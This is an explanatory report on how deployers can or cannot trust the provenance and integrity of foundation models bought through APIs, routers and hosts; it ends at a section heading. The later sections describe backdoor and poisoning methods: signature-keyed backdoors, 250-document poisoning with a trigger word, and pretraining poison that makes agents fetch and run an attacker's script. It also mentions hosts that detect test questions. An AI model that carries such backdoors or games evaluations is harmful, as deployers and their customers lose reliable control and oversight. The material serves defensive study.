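# Provenance and training-pipeline trust for foundation models used through third-party APIs

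## The supply chain behind a model API

A foundation model is a large machine-learning model that a company trains on broad data, mostly text, so that others can adapt it to many uses. Few organisations run one on their own machines. Most send text over the internet to an application programming interface (API), through which one program accepts requests from another, and receive text in return. The deployer is the organisation that builds a product this way and is responsible for what the product does. The developer trained the model. The provider runs the API and may also be the developer. An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves one named model.

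The supply chain includes many organisations besides these three. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists chip makers, cloud companies, firms that supply or label data, application builders and investors. It treats the supply chain as a network because one firm can hold several roles and because user data often flows back upstream to improve the models. A deployer may have a contract with only one of these firms. Firms the deployer never deals with hold most of the model's provenance, meaning the record of its base model, data, training steps and later changes.

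### From a web page to an answer

Take an invented case. An insurance company wants software that summarises claim letters, and it picks a model called Curlew 2.

The developer of Curlew 2 starts by collecting public web pages, licensed archives, computer code, and material from data firms, whose staff also write and grade sample answers. Anyone who can change one of these sources can slightly influence the model, including a stranger who edits a public page before the developer's crawler copies it. Data poisoning means placing material in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of who has a stake in AI supply chains, describes data providers as having significant influence over downstream results, whether or not they work on the models. The insurer sees none of this data and can read only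 the summary, if any, that the developer chooses or is legally required to publish.

Pretraining uses the text to set the model's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers. A training program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and shifts the weights slightly towards a better prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned, and together with the code that runs them they determine what it does. An engineer or intruder with access to the training code could change the outcome at this stage, but the insurer receives only a model name and a release date.

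A model fresh from pretraining is good at continuing text but bad at following instructions. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on much less data, that adapts it to a task or a manner of answering. The developer of Curlew 2 could have fine-tuned weights that another company published instead of pretraining its own model. It could also have used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distilled models are common products. For example, the 6 July entry in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announces GPT-Realtime-2.1 mini as a distilled model but does not name the model whose outputs it was trained on. Sometimes the customer takes part in the training. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, a 2026 paper, describes fine-tuning as joint work in which the upstream company supplies the base model and the computing, and the downstream company supplies specialised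 data. Both companies can then affect the resulting model, though neither knows everything that went into it.

Fine-tuning is also a convenient stage at which to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with the response they want and leaves the rest of the data alone. The model learns to give that response when the trigger is present, but otherwise answers much as it would have without the backdoor, so an insurer that tests it on a few hundred old claim letters has no reason to notice.

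Training produces a set of very large files, which the developer copies into storage, then to the data centres that will run the model, and perhaps to other companies. Anyone with permission to overwrite a copy can replace it with an altered one. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a paper on web security and language models, lists poisoned datasets and backdoored weights among the attacks on this pipeline, and contrasts them with ordinary software attacks, which insert malicious code. These attacks change the model's behaviour instead, so a scan for malicious programs can pass a backdoored file because the backdoor is in the model's numerical weights. The insurer never holds the file, so it cannot compare it with the original.

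The serving software then loads the weights onto chips, splits each request into tokens, and repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. The operator can adjust all of this. The adjustment that matters most here is quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory and computing. A hundred billion weights fill about 200 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, and about 50 at 4 bits. OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts, says in its manual *Provider routing* that quantized models may do worse on some prompts. Its customers can select precision levels from 32 bits down to 4, as well as "unknown".

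A model served through an API can behave differently even when its weights have not changed. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* to keep the weights fixed for each Claude model ID, but reserves the right to change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic. It says these updates are the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. Bugs and their fixes can also change behavior. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models. It kept the model names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

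The provider may add its own text to the insurer's request before it reaches the model. A system prompt is a block of instructions placed ahead of the user's message. Deployers write their own, and the provider can put another above it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, warns that API customers may not know the provider's messages exist, and ranks those messages above the customer's own instructions. In a forum thread called *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a post written on the company's behalf confirmed one case, in which OpenAI appended a sentence about the model's knowledge cutoff for GPT-4o mini, and conceded that it should have documented this. A 2026 thread, *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, contains only users' reports. One developer told GPT-5 mini to behave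 as though the date were 6 February, but the model answered 12 February and cited a system message. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but GPT-5 mini dates from August 2025 and could hardly have produced a current date unless its input included one.

Providers also place classifiers around the model to flag risky requests, which may then go to a different model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors in its coding product Codex that, early in 2026, sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. Anthropic offers a similar fallback that customers have to switch on. According to its *Refusals and fallback*, the response then names the model that produced it, and later turns in the conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Anthropic was less open about another safeguard, which limited Claude Fable 5's usefulness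 for building rival models. Willison (2026) drew attention to these limits in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and in a statement to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologized and agreed to make them visible.

If the insurer buys through an intermediary, one more party handles the request. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, explain that encryption protects each connection separately. The intermediary decrypts the request and forwards it over a new connection, so it can rewrite the instructions, pick another model or edit the answer. It also controls the model name and token count that come back. Some changes, such as converting formats or reusing a stored answer, are part of normal service. The risk is greater when the model works as an agent and calls tools that act on the deployer's machines. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that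 every tool input and output also passes through the intermediary as plain text, and that a coding agent that executes an altered command does so with the developer's authority.

The insurer receives text, a field containing a model name, a token count and a bill. It has black-box access, meaning that it can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights or the computation.

### Routes to the same name

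How much of that path stays dark depends on where the deployer buys.

| Route | Who runs the weights | What the deployer can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own API | The developer | The model ID, release notes, the developer's documentation |
| Cloud reseller | The cloud company, or the developer selling through it | The model ID and the cloud company's terms |
| Host of open-weight models | Any company with enough chips | The model name and sometimes the precision; the published weights allow a comparison |
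| Router | Whichever host the router selects | The available hosts, their prices and any precision they state |
| Shadow API | Unknown | A claimed model name, often without a company behind it |
| Product with an unnamed model | The product's vendor or a supplier it chose | The product's behaviour and the vendor's contract |

Buying directly from the developer removes the most parties from the supply chain, but the model behind a name can still change. OpenAI regularly repoints "chat-latest" to a newer model, and "gpt-5.6" points to one model in a family of three. Some older short Claude names point to the latest dated version, while from the 4.6 generation on, an ID without a date refers to a fixed version. A deployer can't tell from the form of a name whether it is fixed, so they have to look it up.

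The label on a cloud service can be just as uninformative about who runs the model. According to AWS's *Data protection*, Amazon copies a model developer's software into Amazon Bedrock accounts that the developer cannot access. The developer therefore cannot see customers' prompts, but it also cannot check what is running, so the deployer relies on Amazon for that. Amazon also sells Claude Platform on AWS, which has the same models and model IDs as Anthropic's own API, according to AWS's *Available models*. Google Cloud likewise lists Claude in "Anthropic managed" and "Google managed" forms, and Anthropic supports automatic provider-side fallback only in the "Anthropic managed" form.

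Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download, but running the models can require a lot of hardware. The official guide for one such model, Kimi K2, puts the smallest installation for long inputs at 16 data-centre chips. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites that figure to explain why deployers turn to outside hosts, and describes how a host's service can differ from what it advertises. An honest host may use different software. Another may lower the model's precision without telling anyone, or keep a mixed pool of machines in which some are much worse than the rest. A host may also deceive customers deliberately, by serving a different model under the requested name or by recognising test questions and sending only those to the real one.

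OpenRouter, a router that offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers, separates the choice of model from the choice of host. By default it picks a host for a request at random, favouring those that do well on price, speed and reliability, and tries another if that one fails. Follow-up messages tend to stay with the same host, but two unrelated requests a minute apart can go to different hosts running the model at different precision. Even a single host may list the same model twice, as a standard endpoint and a "turbo" one. Customers can avoid much of this uncertainty by naming the hosts they accept, filtering by precision and forbidding substitutes. They can also list other models to try, and under OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* a refusal on moderation grounds is enough to send the request to the next model on that list.

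*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines shadow APIs as services that resell a proprietary model using their own credentials, get around the developer's regional limits, and do not document how they access the model. They attract buyers who face high prices, payment barriers or regional blocks. The paper's audit found some whose answers suggested a different model from the one advertised. The definition excludes documented resellers and routers that disclose their hosts. A finished product can also contain an unnamed model, and this is probably common. A shop that adds a vendor's chatbot to its website may never have seen a model name, and the vendor can change models at any time unless the contract forbids it.

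### Four separate questions

A deployer who asks "can we trust this model?" is asking about at least four things, and different people hold the answers.

Identity concerns which model answered. Wu, Ying and colleagues point out that the model name in a hosted API is a claim without cryptographic proof. They write the full claim as C = (m, ν, q, φ, E), where m is the model family, ν the version, q the numerical precision, φ the settings for generating and serving text, and E the behaviour of the API itself, such as how it formats tool calls. A provider can be right about m and wrong about any of the others. All five matter to a deployer, because a test passed at 16 bits is weaker evidence about the same weights at 4 bits. Whoever runs the weights can know all of them.

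Lineage covers the earlier models that a model was built from, through further training or distillation. The model can inherit faults and licence terms from them. Training content covers the data used to train the model and who could write to that data. Both are matters for the developer, whose knowledge may be incomplete. For example, a purchased dataset can contain unlabelled outputs from another model.

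Integrity concerns whether anyone hid or altered something along the way, such as a backdoor, a swapped file, an undisclosed system message or an edited answer. It overlaps with training content, since a poisoned web page belongs to both, but the two need separate evidence. A complete list of training sources would show what the model was trained on but could leave a backdoor undiscovered, because the person who planted it may be the only one who knows about it.

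Suppose the insurer buys from the developer, uses a fixed model ID, and has confirmed that the genuine Curlew 2 answers every request at full precision. The developer made Curlew 2 by fine-tuning another company's published weights and never disclosed this. The pretraining text included a public forum where repair shops had spent months posting inflated cost estimates, so the model's summaries now present those prices as normal. During fine-tuning, a contractor secretly added examples that teach the model to leave out a claimant's earlier claims whenever a letter carries a certain reference code. An identity check would reveal none of these problems, because the genuine Curlew 2 has all three. Even if the developer fixed them, the insurer could still move to a cheaper host next month and get a different model under the same name.

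## What reputation and outside testing can show in theory

A deployer rarely has time to investigate all four questions, so it usually buys from a well-known company and assumes the company would not risk its reputation by selling a bad product. This assumption is good for much of what the deployer buys, and economists have worked out when it holds.

### Why a well-known seller keeps its promises

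Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a firm will supply the quality it promised if no court can force it to. In their model, a firm can make a good product, or secretly make a cheap one and charge the same price. Customers who discover the cheating after using the product tell everyone else, and nobody buys from that firm again. This threat doesn't work if competition has pushed the price down to cost, because an honest firm then makes nothing on future sales and loses nothing by forfeiting them. The firm stays honest only if its margins on future sales are worth more than the quick profit from cheating.

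Let H be what an honest firm earns per period above its recoverable costs, C what it earns in the one period in which it cheats, and r the interest rate per period. Honesty is worth H/r today and cheating is worth C/(1 + r), so the firm stays honest when

C/H < (1 + r)/r

At an interest rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so one period of cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the honest profit.

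Large AI developers fit this model fairly well. They have spent heavily on training and on their brands, and they could not recover that money if customers left. Deployers can often switch to a rival with a small change to their code. Many also run their own evaluations and complain in public, as some did when they noticed that OpenAI had apparently added a date to their prompts. The law adds some pressure too. A company that promises one model in a contract and knowingly serves another can face a claim for breach or misrepresentation, though a lawsuit is most useful where the customer can prove what it received. Klein and Leffler deliberately left the courts out of their model, but they noted that writing quality into a contract and suing over it can be expensive.

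The model also shows which sellers have less reason to be honest. Klein and Leffler assume that customers know which firm supplied them, and that a disgraced firm can't reopen under a new name. But a shadow API can reopen under a new name, and a router's customer who never checked which host handled the request can't punish the right one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), a paper on how providers bill for tokens, describes a growing number of small providers that have less reputation to lose.

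### What customers never find out

Klein and Leffler's argument covers what economists call experience qualities, which a customer discovers by using the product. An API's speed and downtime are experience qualities, and the quality of its summaries mostly is too. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, which normal use does not reveal and which cost extra to check. In their example, a patient whose appendix is removed recovers whether or not it was diseased, and cannot tell which was the case.

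Provenance is mostly a credence quality. More specifically, it resembles what *Contesting fake news* (2025), an economics paper on competition between news sources, calls a label credence good, which has attributes that stay hidden even after the customer consumes it. Free-range eggs are an example, because they can taste the same as other eggs. Likewise, the insurer's summaries would look much the same whether the developer of Curlew 2 had pretrained the model itself or fine-tuned someone else's.

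This greatly weakens the case for reputation. Suppose customers discover the cheating with probability d in each period, instead of always discovering it after one. The firm then stays honest when C/H < 1 + d/r. With d = 1 and r = 5%, the limit is 21, as before. With d = 1%, it falls to 1.2, so the firm gains by cheating if that raises its profit by more than a fifth. With d = 0, any increase in profit makes cheating worthwhile.

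*The Market for "Lemons"*, George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, described how honest sellers also suffer when only sellers know the quality of their goods. Suppose deployers would pay $12 for a batch of answers from a model with carefully documented training data and $6 for the same batch from an undocumented one. If half the models on sale are documented and deployers can't tell which, they offer $9. A seller whose costs rise to $10 with documentation then loses money and stops documenting. Buyers come to expect undocumented models and pay $6. Real developers have other reasons to keep records, such as finding their own mistakes, so documentation need not disappear. But customers who can't check the records won't pay much extra for them.

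Credence frauds sometimes come to light because somebody pays to investigate. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* mentions the car industry's falsified emissions data. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests because their software detected the test and reduced emissions while it ran. Measurements on the road eventually exposed this. Regulation and a famous brand did not prevent the fraud, though the company paid heavily after it was discovered.

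### How much a clean record proves

Bayes' rule gives the right weight to a good reputation. Write the chance that a model is compromised as odds, so that 1% becomes 1 to 99. Then

odds after seeing the good name = odds before × P(good name | compromised) / P(good name | sound)

A good reputation is evidence that a model is sound only to the extent that a compromised model would have earned a worse one. Suppose 95% of sound models have a good reputation, and a model initially has a 1% chance of having a certain fault. If the fault would have ruined the reputation of 95% of the models that had it, the likelihood ratio for a good reputation is 0.05/0.95, and a model with a good reputation has only about a 0.05% chance of having the fault. If the fault never causes a complaint, the ratio is 0.95/0.95 and the chance stays at 1%.

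If a fault appears in a fraction q of queries, and queries are independent, the probability that it never appears in N queries is (1 − q)^N. Over a billion queries, a fault that affects one query in a million should appear about a thousand times, and the chance that it never appears is around 10^-434. A fault that affects one query in a trillion has a 0.999 probability of never appearing.

Somebody also has to recognise the fault and report it. If each person who meets it does so with probability s, the chance of hearing nothing becomes (1 − qs)^N. For a billion queries:

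| Share of queries showing the fault | No report if everyone who meets it reports | No report if 1 in 100 does | No report if 1 in 10,000 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | practically 0 | 0.00005 | 0.90 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.37 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 0.9999999 |

Whether users can tell that something is wrong matters more here than how many users there are. Users quickly report an answer full of gibberish. The inflated repair prices that Curlew 2 learned from a forum could appear in a large share of its summaries for years, because each price looks plausible and readers have no correct price to compare it with. In this case, q is high and s is close to zero.

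More traffic makes rare faults more likely to appear, which helps when people can recognise them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that deployed language models handle billions of queries a day, while evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands. At a billion queries a day, a fault that occurs once in a trillion queries would have a 67% chance of appearing within three years, although the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

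The calculation assumes that q is the same for every user, but a planted fault may affect some users more than others. The contractor in the insurer's case taught Curlew 2 to omit earlier claims when a letter carries a certain reference code. If that code appears on one in twenty of the insurer's letters but never in anyone else's traffic, even a billion queries from other users would provide no evidence about whether the fault exists.

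Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, put a number on this problem. Let a trigger occur in a fraction ε of test inputs and δ of real inputs, and let L be the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester runs m random test inputs and estimates the harm the model will do in use. Srivastava proved that, for either a safe model or its backdoored twin, the estimate will be wrong on average by at least

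(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Suppose the code appears on 5% of the insurer's letters but in only one in 100,000 test inputs, and that L = 1. After 10,000 tests the bound is still about 0.011, compared with a total extra harm of 0.05. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't necessarily help. Srivastava also proved that if the triggers are scattered over the inputs in a suitably random way, every new test has the same chance ε of hitting one, however the tester chooses it.

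*Missing data as data* gives the example of a city with no reported burglaries, which is much better evidence that burglary is rare if 99% of residents answered the survey than if 10% did. Similarly, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance advises against using side effects that patients and doctors choose to report to estimate how common those effects are. A provider that has received no complaints about a model's origins is like the city with the 10% response rate, because hardly anyone could have had a complaint to make.

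### The rule of three

The insurer can run its own tests. If it checks n claim letters and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident that the true rate of faulty letters is at most 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean results is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is close to 3/n. The statistician Hanley published this rule in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* explains it to surgeons, with patients in place of letters.

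With 300 clean letters, the insurer can put an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate. If it handles 100,000 letters a year, that could still mean up to a thousand bad summaries. It would need three million clean tests to lower the limit to one in a million. Higher confidence also requires more tests. If a trigger appears in one test input per thousand, Srivastava calculates that a tester needs 2,996 queries for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

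These figures assume that the tests resemble the letters the insurer will receive, that the results are independent, that the model stays the same, and that the checker notices every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the insurer's clerks notice only half the bad summaries, the limit doubles to 6/n. If they compare each summary with the letter but never with the claimant's file, they will miss every earlier claim that the model left out, however many letters they test.

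The limit is also not the most likely failure rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback compared the rule with Bayesian estimates, which start from a prior belief about the rate and update it. Even priors meant to express ignorance give different estimates. After 300 clean tests, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of 0.33%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.17%. Winkler and colleagues recommend putting real knowledge into the prior, and warn that a deliberately cautious figure can lead to bad decisions later. For a deployer, that knowledge would include the model's provenance, such as who trained it and who could alter it.

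Jones and colleagues found a way to forecast rare bad answers from a small test. They estimated each query's probability of producing a bad answer, rather than recording only whether it did. That probability can be well above zero even when the sampled answer is fine. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, so they could extrapolate to larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source. It probably wouldn't find a well-made backdoor, because queries without the trigger may show no increase in the probability of a bad answer.

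### Backdoors that testing cannot find

The backdoors discussed so far are hard to find because there are too many possible inputs to test, but a tester with enough patience or luck might still hit the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can hide a backdoor without relying on the tester's bad luck. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making tiny changes, such as to the last digits of the loan amount. It could sell this service to applicants.

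The construction uses digital signatures, which software companies use to prove that an update is theirs. The signer uses a private key to create a signature for any message, and publishes a verification key that anyone can use to check that the signature matches the message. Nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key, even after seeing many examples.

Snoogle starts with an honestly trained model h. It treats each input as having three parts: the main content w, one bit y, and a block of bits σ in places where small changes don't matter. The backdoored model then works as follows:

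1. It checks whether σ is a valid signature of w and y together.
2. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer that y specifies.
3. If it is not, the model returns whatever h would have returned.

To use the backdoor, Snoogle sets y to the answer it wants, signs w and y with its private key, and writes the signature into σ. For an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

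The proof relies on the two models differing only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester who found such an input would have forged a signature, which is infeasible by assumption. So no efficient tester with black-box access can distinguish the backdoored model from the honest one with more than a negligible advantage. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that the backdoor is non-replicable, so someone who sees many doctored applications still can't doctor a new one. Further training may not remove the backdoor either. They showed how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same answers but isn't changed by ordinary gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights.

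Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can inspect the model may be able to see the signature check, which they did not try to hide in this version. That person still couldn't trigger the backdoor, because the verification key doesn't help them sign inputs.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a backdoor can be undetectable even in a white-box test, where the tester has the weights and training data, but only for models much simpler than foundation models. The main proof covers random Fourier features, a method that fills a network's single hidden layer with random numbers and trains only the output layer. The attacker uses the correct data and follows the training procedure, but picks random numbers that contain a faint periodic pattern along a secret direction. Finding the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular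 grids of points in many dimensions) that underlie much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. A similar construction works for one-hidden-layer networks that use the common ReLU activation function, under a different assumption. A client could therefore verify all the data and every training step and still receive a backdoored model, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

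Later papers have found this white-box result less alarming than it first looked. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it covers only single-layer networks with weights from a known random distribution, and that it was not tested on any real architecture. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the lattice-based version, an outsider without the key can efficiently find more powerful doctored inputs than the key holder can. It presents a stronger backdoor for deep networks, where the honest and tampered weights are so close in distribution that even unlimited computing power gives little help in distinguishing them. However, this backdoor does something different, as its key lets the holder find pairs of very different inputs to which the model gives nearly the same output. Ordinary language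 models also don't meet the special conditions it requires, which include a first layer of random numbers that training never changes.

### Language models and real attackers

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues extended the white-box theory to language models, under strong assumptions, in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They convert the network into a circuit of logic gates, insert the backdoor, scramble the circuit using indistinguishability obfuscation, and convert it back. They also assume a way to hide a secret code in ordinary text, for example through deliberate typing errors. The backdoor is undetectable in comparison with an honest model scrambled the same way, but developers don't scramble their models like this. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical", and Bogdanov and colleagues judge the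 obfuscation far from practical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a more concrete attack that compiles cryptographic functions into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Efficient testers can't trigger that backdoor even with access to the weights, but they might still notice the tampering, so the attack falls short of full white-box undetectability.

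The simple signature construction is enough to hide a backdoor from an API customer, who can't inspect the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote their proof for models that output a class or a number, but the argument applies to any two systems that behave identically on every input without a valid signature. A provider could put the signature check in its serving software and send signed requests to a different model, leaving the advertised model's weights unchanged. The customer would then have no realistic chance of finding the check through testing.

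The theorem assumes that secure signatures exist, as does most of internet security. It also assumes that the tester sees only the model's answers and is never given a signed input. A real API also reveals response times, and a deployer that keeps its logs may hold a signed input after an attack, which it could replay to see the strange behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers, a defence that needs no detection. This can destroy a signature if the noise is larger than the attacker's changes, but an attacker who expects it can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, and too much noise also degrades the answers to ordinary inputs.

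The attacker must also control the model or the software that serves it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoning some training data is not enough for this kind of secrecy when the secret rule enters training only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples and full access to the model can run the same training and learn it too. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attack and the defence improved together, and when it was a cryptographically hard rule, both stayed at chance. An API customer can't use this defence, because they have neither the weights nor a set of triggered examples. Data poisoning can still work very well against someone who doesn't know where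 to look, as the experiments in the next section show.

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that when an untrusted party has trained a classifier, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed". That is sound advice about the limits of a clean test, but it isn't evidence that any developer has planted a backdoor. The theorem shows what a capable attacker could do, not whether anyone had the motive and the access. Real attackers may also use cruder methods that existing detectors sometimes catch. A model with a signature backdoor passes black-box tests as often as an honestly trained one, so by Bayes' rule, passing doesn't change the odds that a model has such a backdoor. If the insurer put the chance of one in Curlew 2 at one in a thousand before testing, its estimate should be the same after a million clean summaries. Only evidence from outside the tests could change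 that estimate, such as who had access to the weights and the serving software and who checked their work.

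## Experiments that plant hidden behaviour through training data

Snoogle, the company that hid a backdoor in the bank's loan model, controlled the whole training process. Most people who might want to tamper with Curlew 2 can only post something on the internet and hope that the developer's crawler picks it up. Several groups have trained language models from scratch to find out how much an attacker can achieve that way.

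*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) argued that attackers can feasibly get text into a training set. Some public datasets consist of web addresses rather than files, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content there. An attacker can also edit Wikipedia, where Carlini and colleagues estimated that as much as 6.5% of the text was open to manipulation. These routes reach only a small part of a modern training set, though. Wikipedia supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open collection of pretraining text, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026).

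In 2024 Yiming Zhang and colleagues showed, in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data can plant several kinds of backdoor. For a model trained on a trillion tokens, 0.1% is a billion tokens, or roughly 7,500 long novels. If attackers always needed the same share, larger models would be safer simply because they are trained on more text.

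### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether the success of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), they trained 72 models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Half of the models were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing efficiently, which meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest and 260 billion for the largest. The other half, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, were trained on half or double that number of tokens per parameter. Each model's training data also included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, placed at random.

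The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. The payload, meaning the behaviour the attacker wants, was gibberish. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. The team counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

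The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter model was still vulnerable, although it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the 600-million-parameter model. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smaller model's training data and 0.00016% of the larger one's.

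Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They planted it in a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family by resuming training from a published intermediate checkpoint, and in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000.

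The gibberish experiment ended with pretraining, so it doesn't show whether that backdoor would have survived into a finished product. In the language-switching experiment, further clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor. Immediately after one round of poisoning, the Pythia model also switched language for some phrases that resembled the trigger. Clean training soon stopped these false activations but left much of the backdoor in place, which would make it harder to discover by accident.

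Fine-tuning against the planted behaviour worked much better. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it almost to zero in Pythia. But the researchers knew what they had planted and chose examples that countered it. A developer that doesn't know about a backdoor would have to rely on its general safety training happening to cover the right behaviour.

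### From training text to a command

A backdoor in a model that runs commands can do more damage than one that makes a model output gibberish. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* whether poisoned pretraining data alone could create such a backdoor, and whether it would survive the training that turns a raw model into a product. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that answers requests with shell commands (text instructions that a computer carries out).

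This post-training used only clean data. The models trained first on more than 140,000 worked examples, then on about 9,400 pairs of better and worse answers to safety-related requests, and finally on 200 shell tasks with an automatic reward for correct results.

The planted command downloads a script from the attacker's web address and runs it. The attacker can change the script at any time, so a model that has memorised one fixed command gives the attacker lasting and flexible access. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur on Anthropic's machines without the attacker doing anything.

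They tested each trigger on about 1,000 requests, with 32 tries per request. At 0.1% poison, after all post-training, the agents produced the planted command at these rates:

| Model size | File path, at least once in 32 tries | File path, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
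| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the 32-try rates because a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This makes sense for the file path, which an agent inside the targeted company might see all day. The 32-try rates are less informative about how often a single planted string would work. The tries are also far from independent. In one 4-billion run, the rare string worked in 3.96% of single tries. If every request had the same chance, 32 tries would have succeeded on 73% of requests, but they succeeded on only 20%, so most requests did not set off the backdoor even once.

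The figures in the table are averages of three training runs, and the runs differed a lot. For the file path, the 1.7-billion model's 32-try rate ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The 4-billion model was more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%.

Clean post-training did almost nothing to remove the strongest backdoor. The 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before post-training, it averaged 30.2% and was 1.3% in one run. Hu and colleagues think this is because the raw model had not yet learned the test's chat format. A developer who tested the raw model could therefore have seen little sign of the backdoor, then made it work through their own harmless training.

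The model also learned a general rule about paths. It ran the command about as often for paths that never appeared in the poisoned data as for those that did.

The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose gave the 92.7% result, while sample conversations that showed an agent obeying the trigger gave 3.2%. The more effective style is also harder to filter out of training data, because a fake conversation with an agent is much easier to spot than a plain-looking technical page.

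### A fixed number or a percentage

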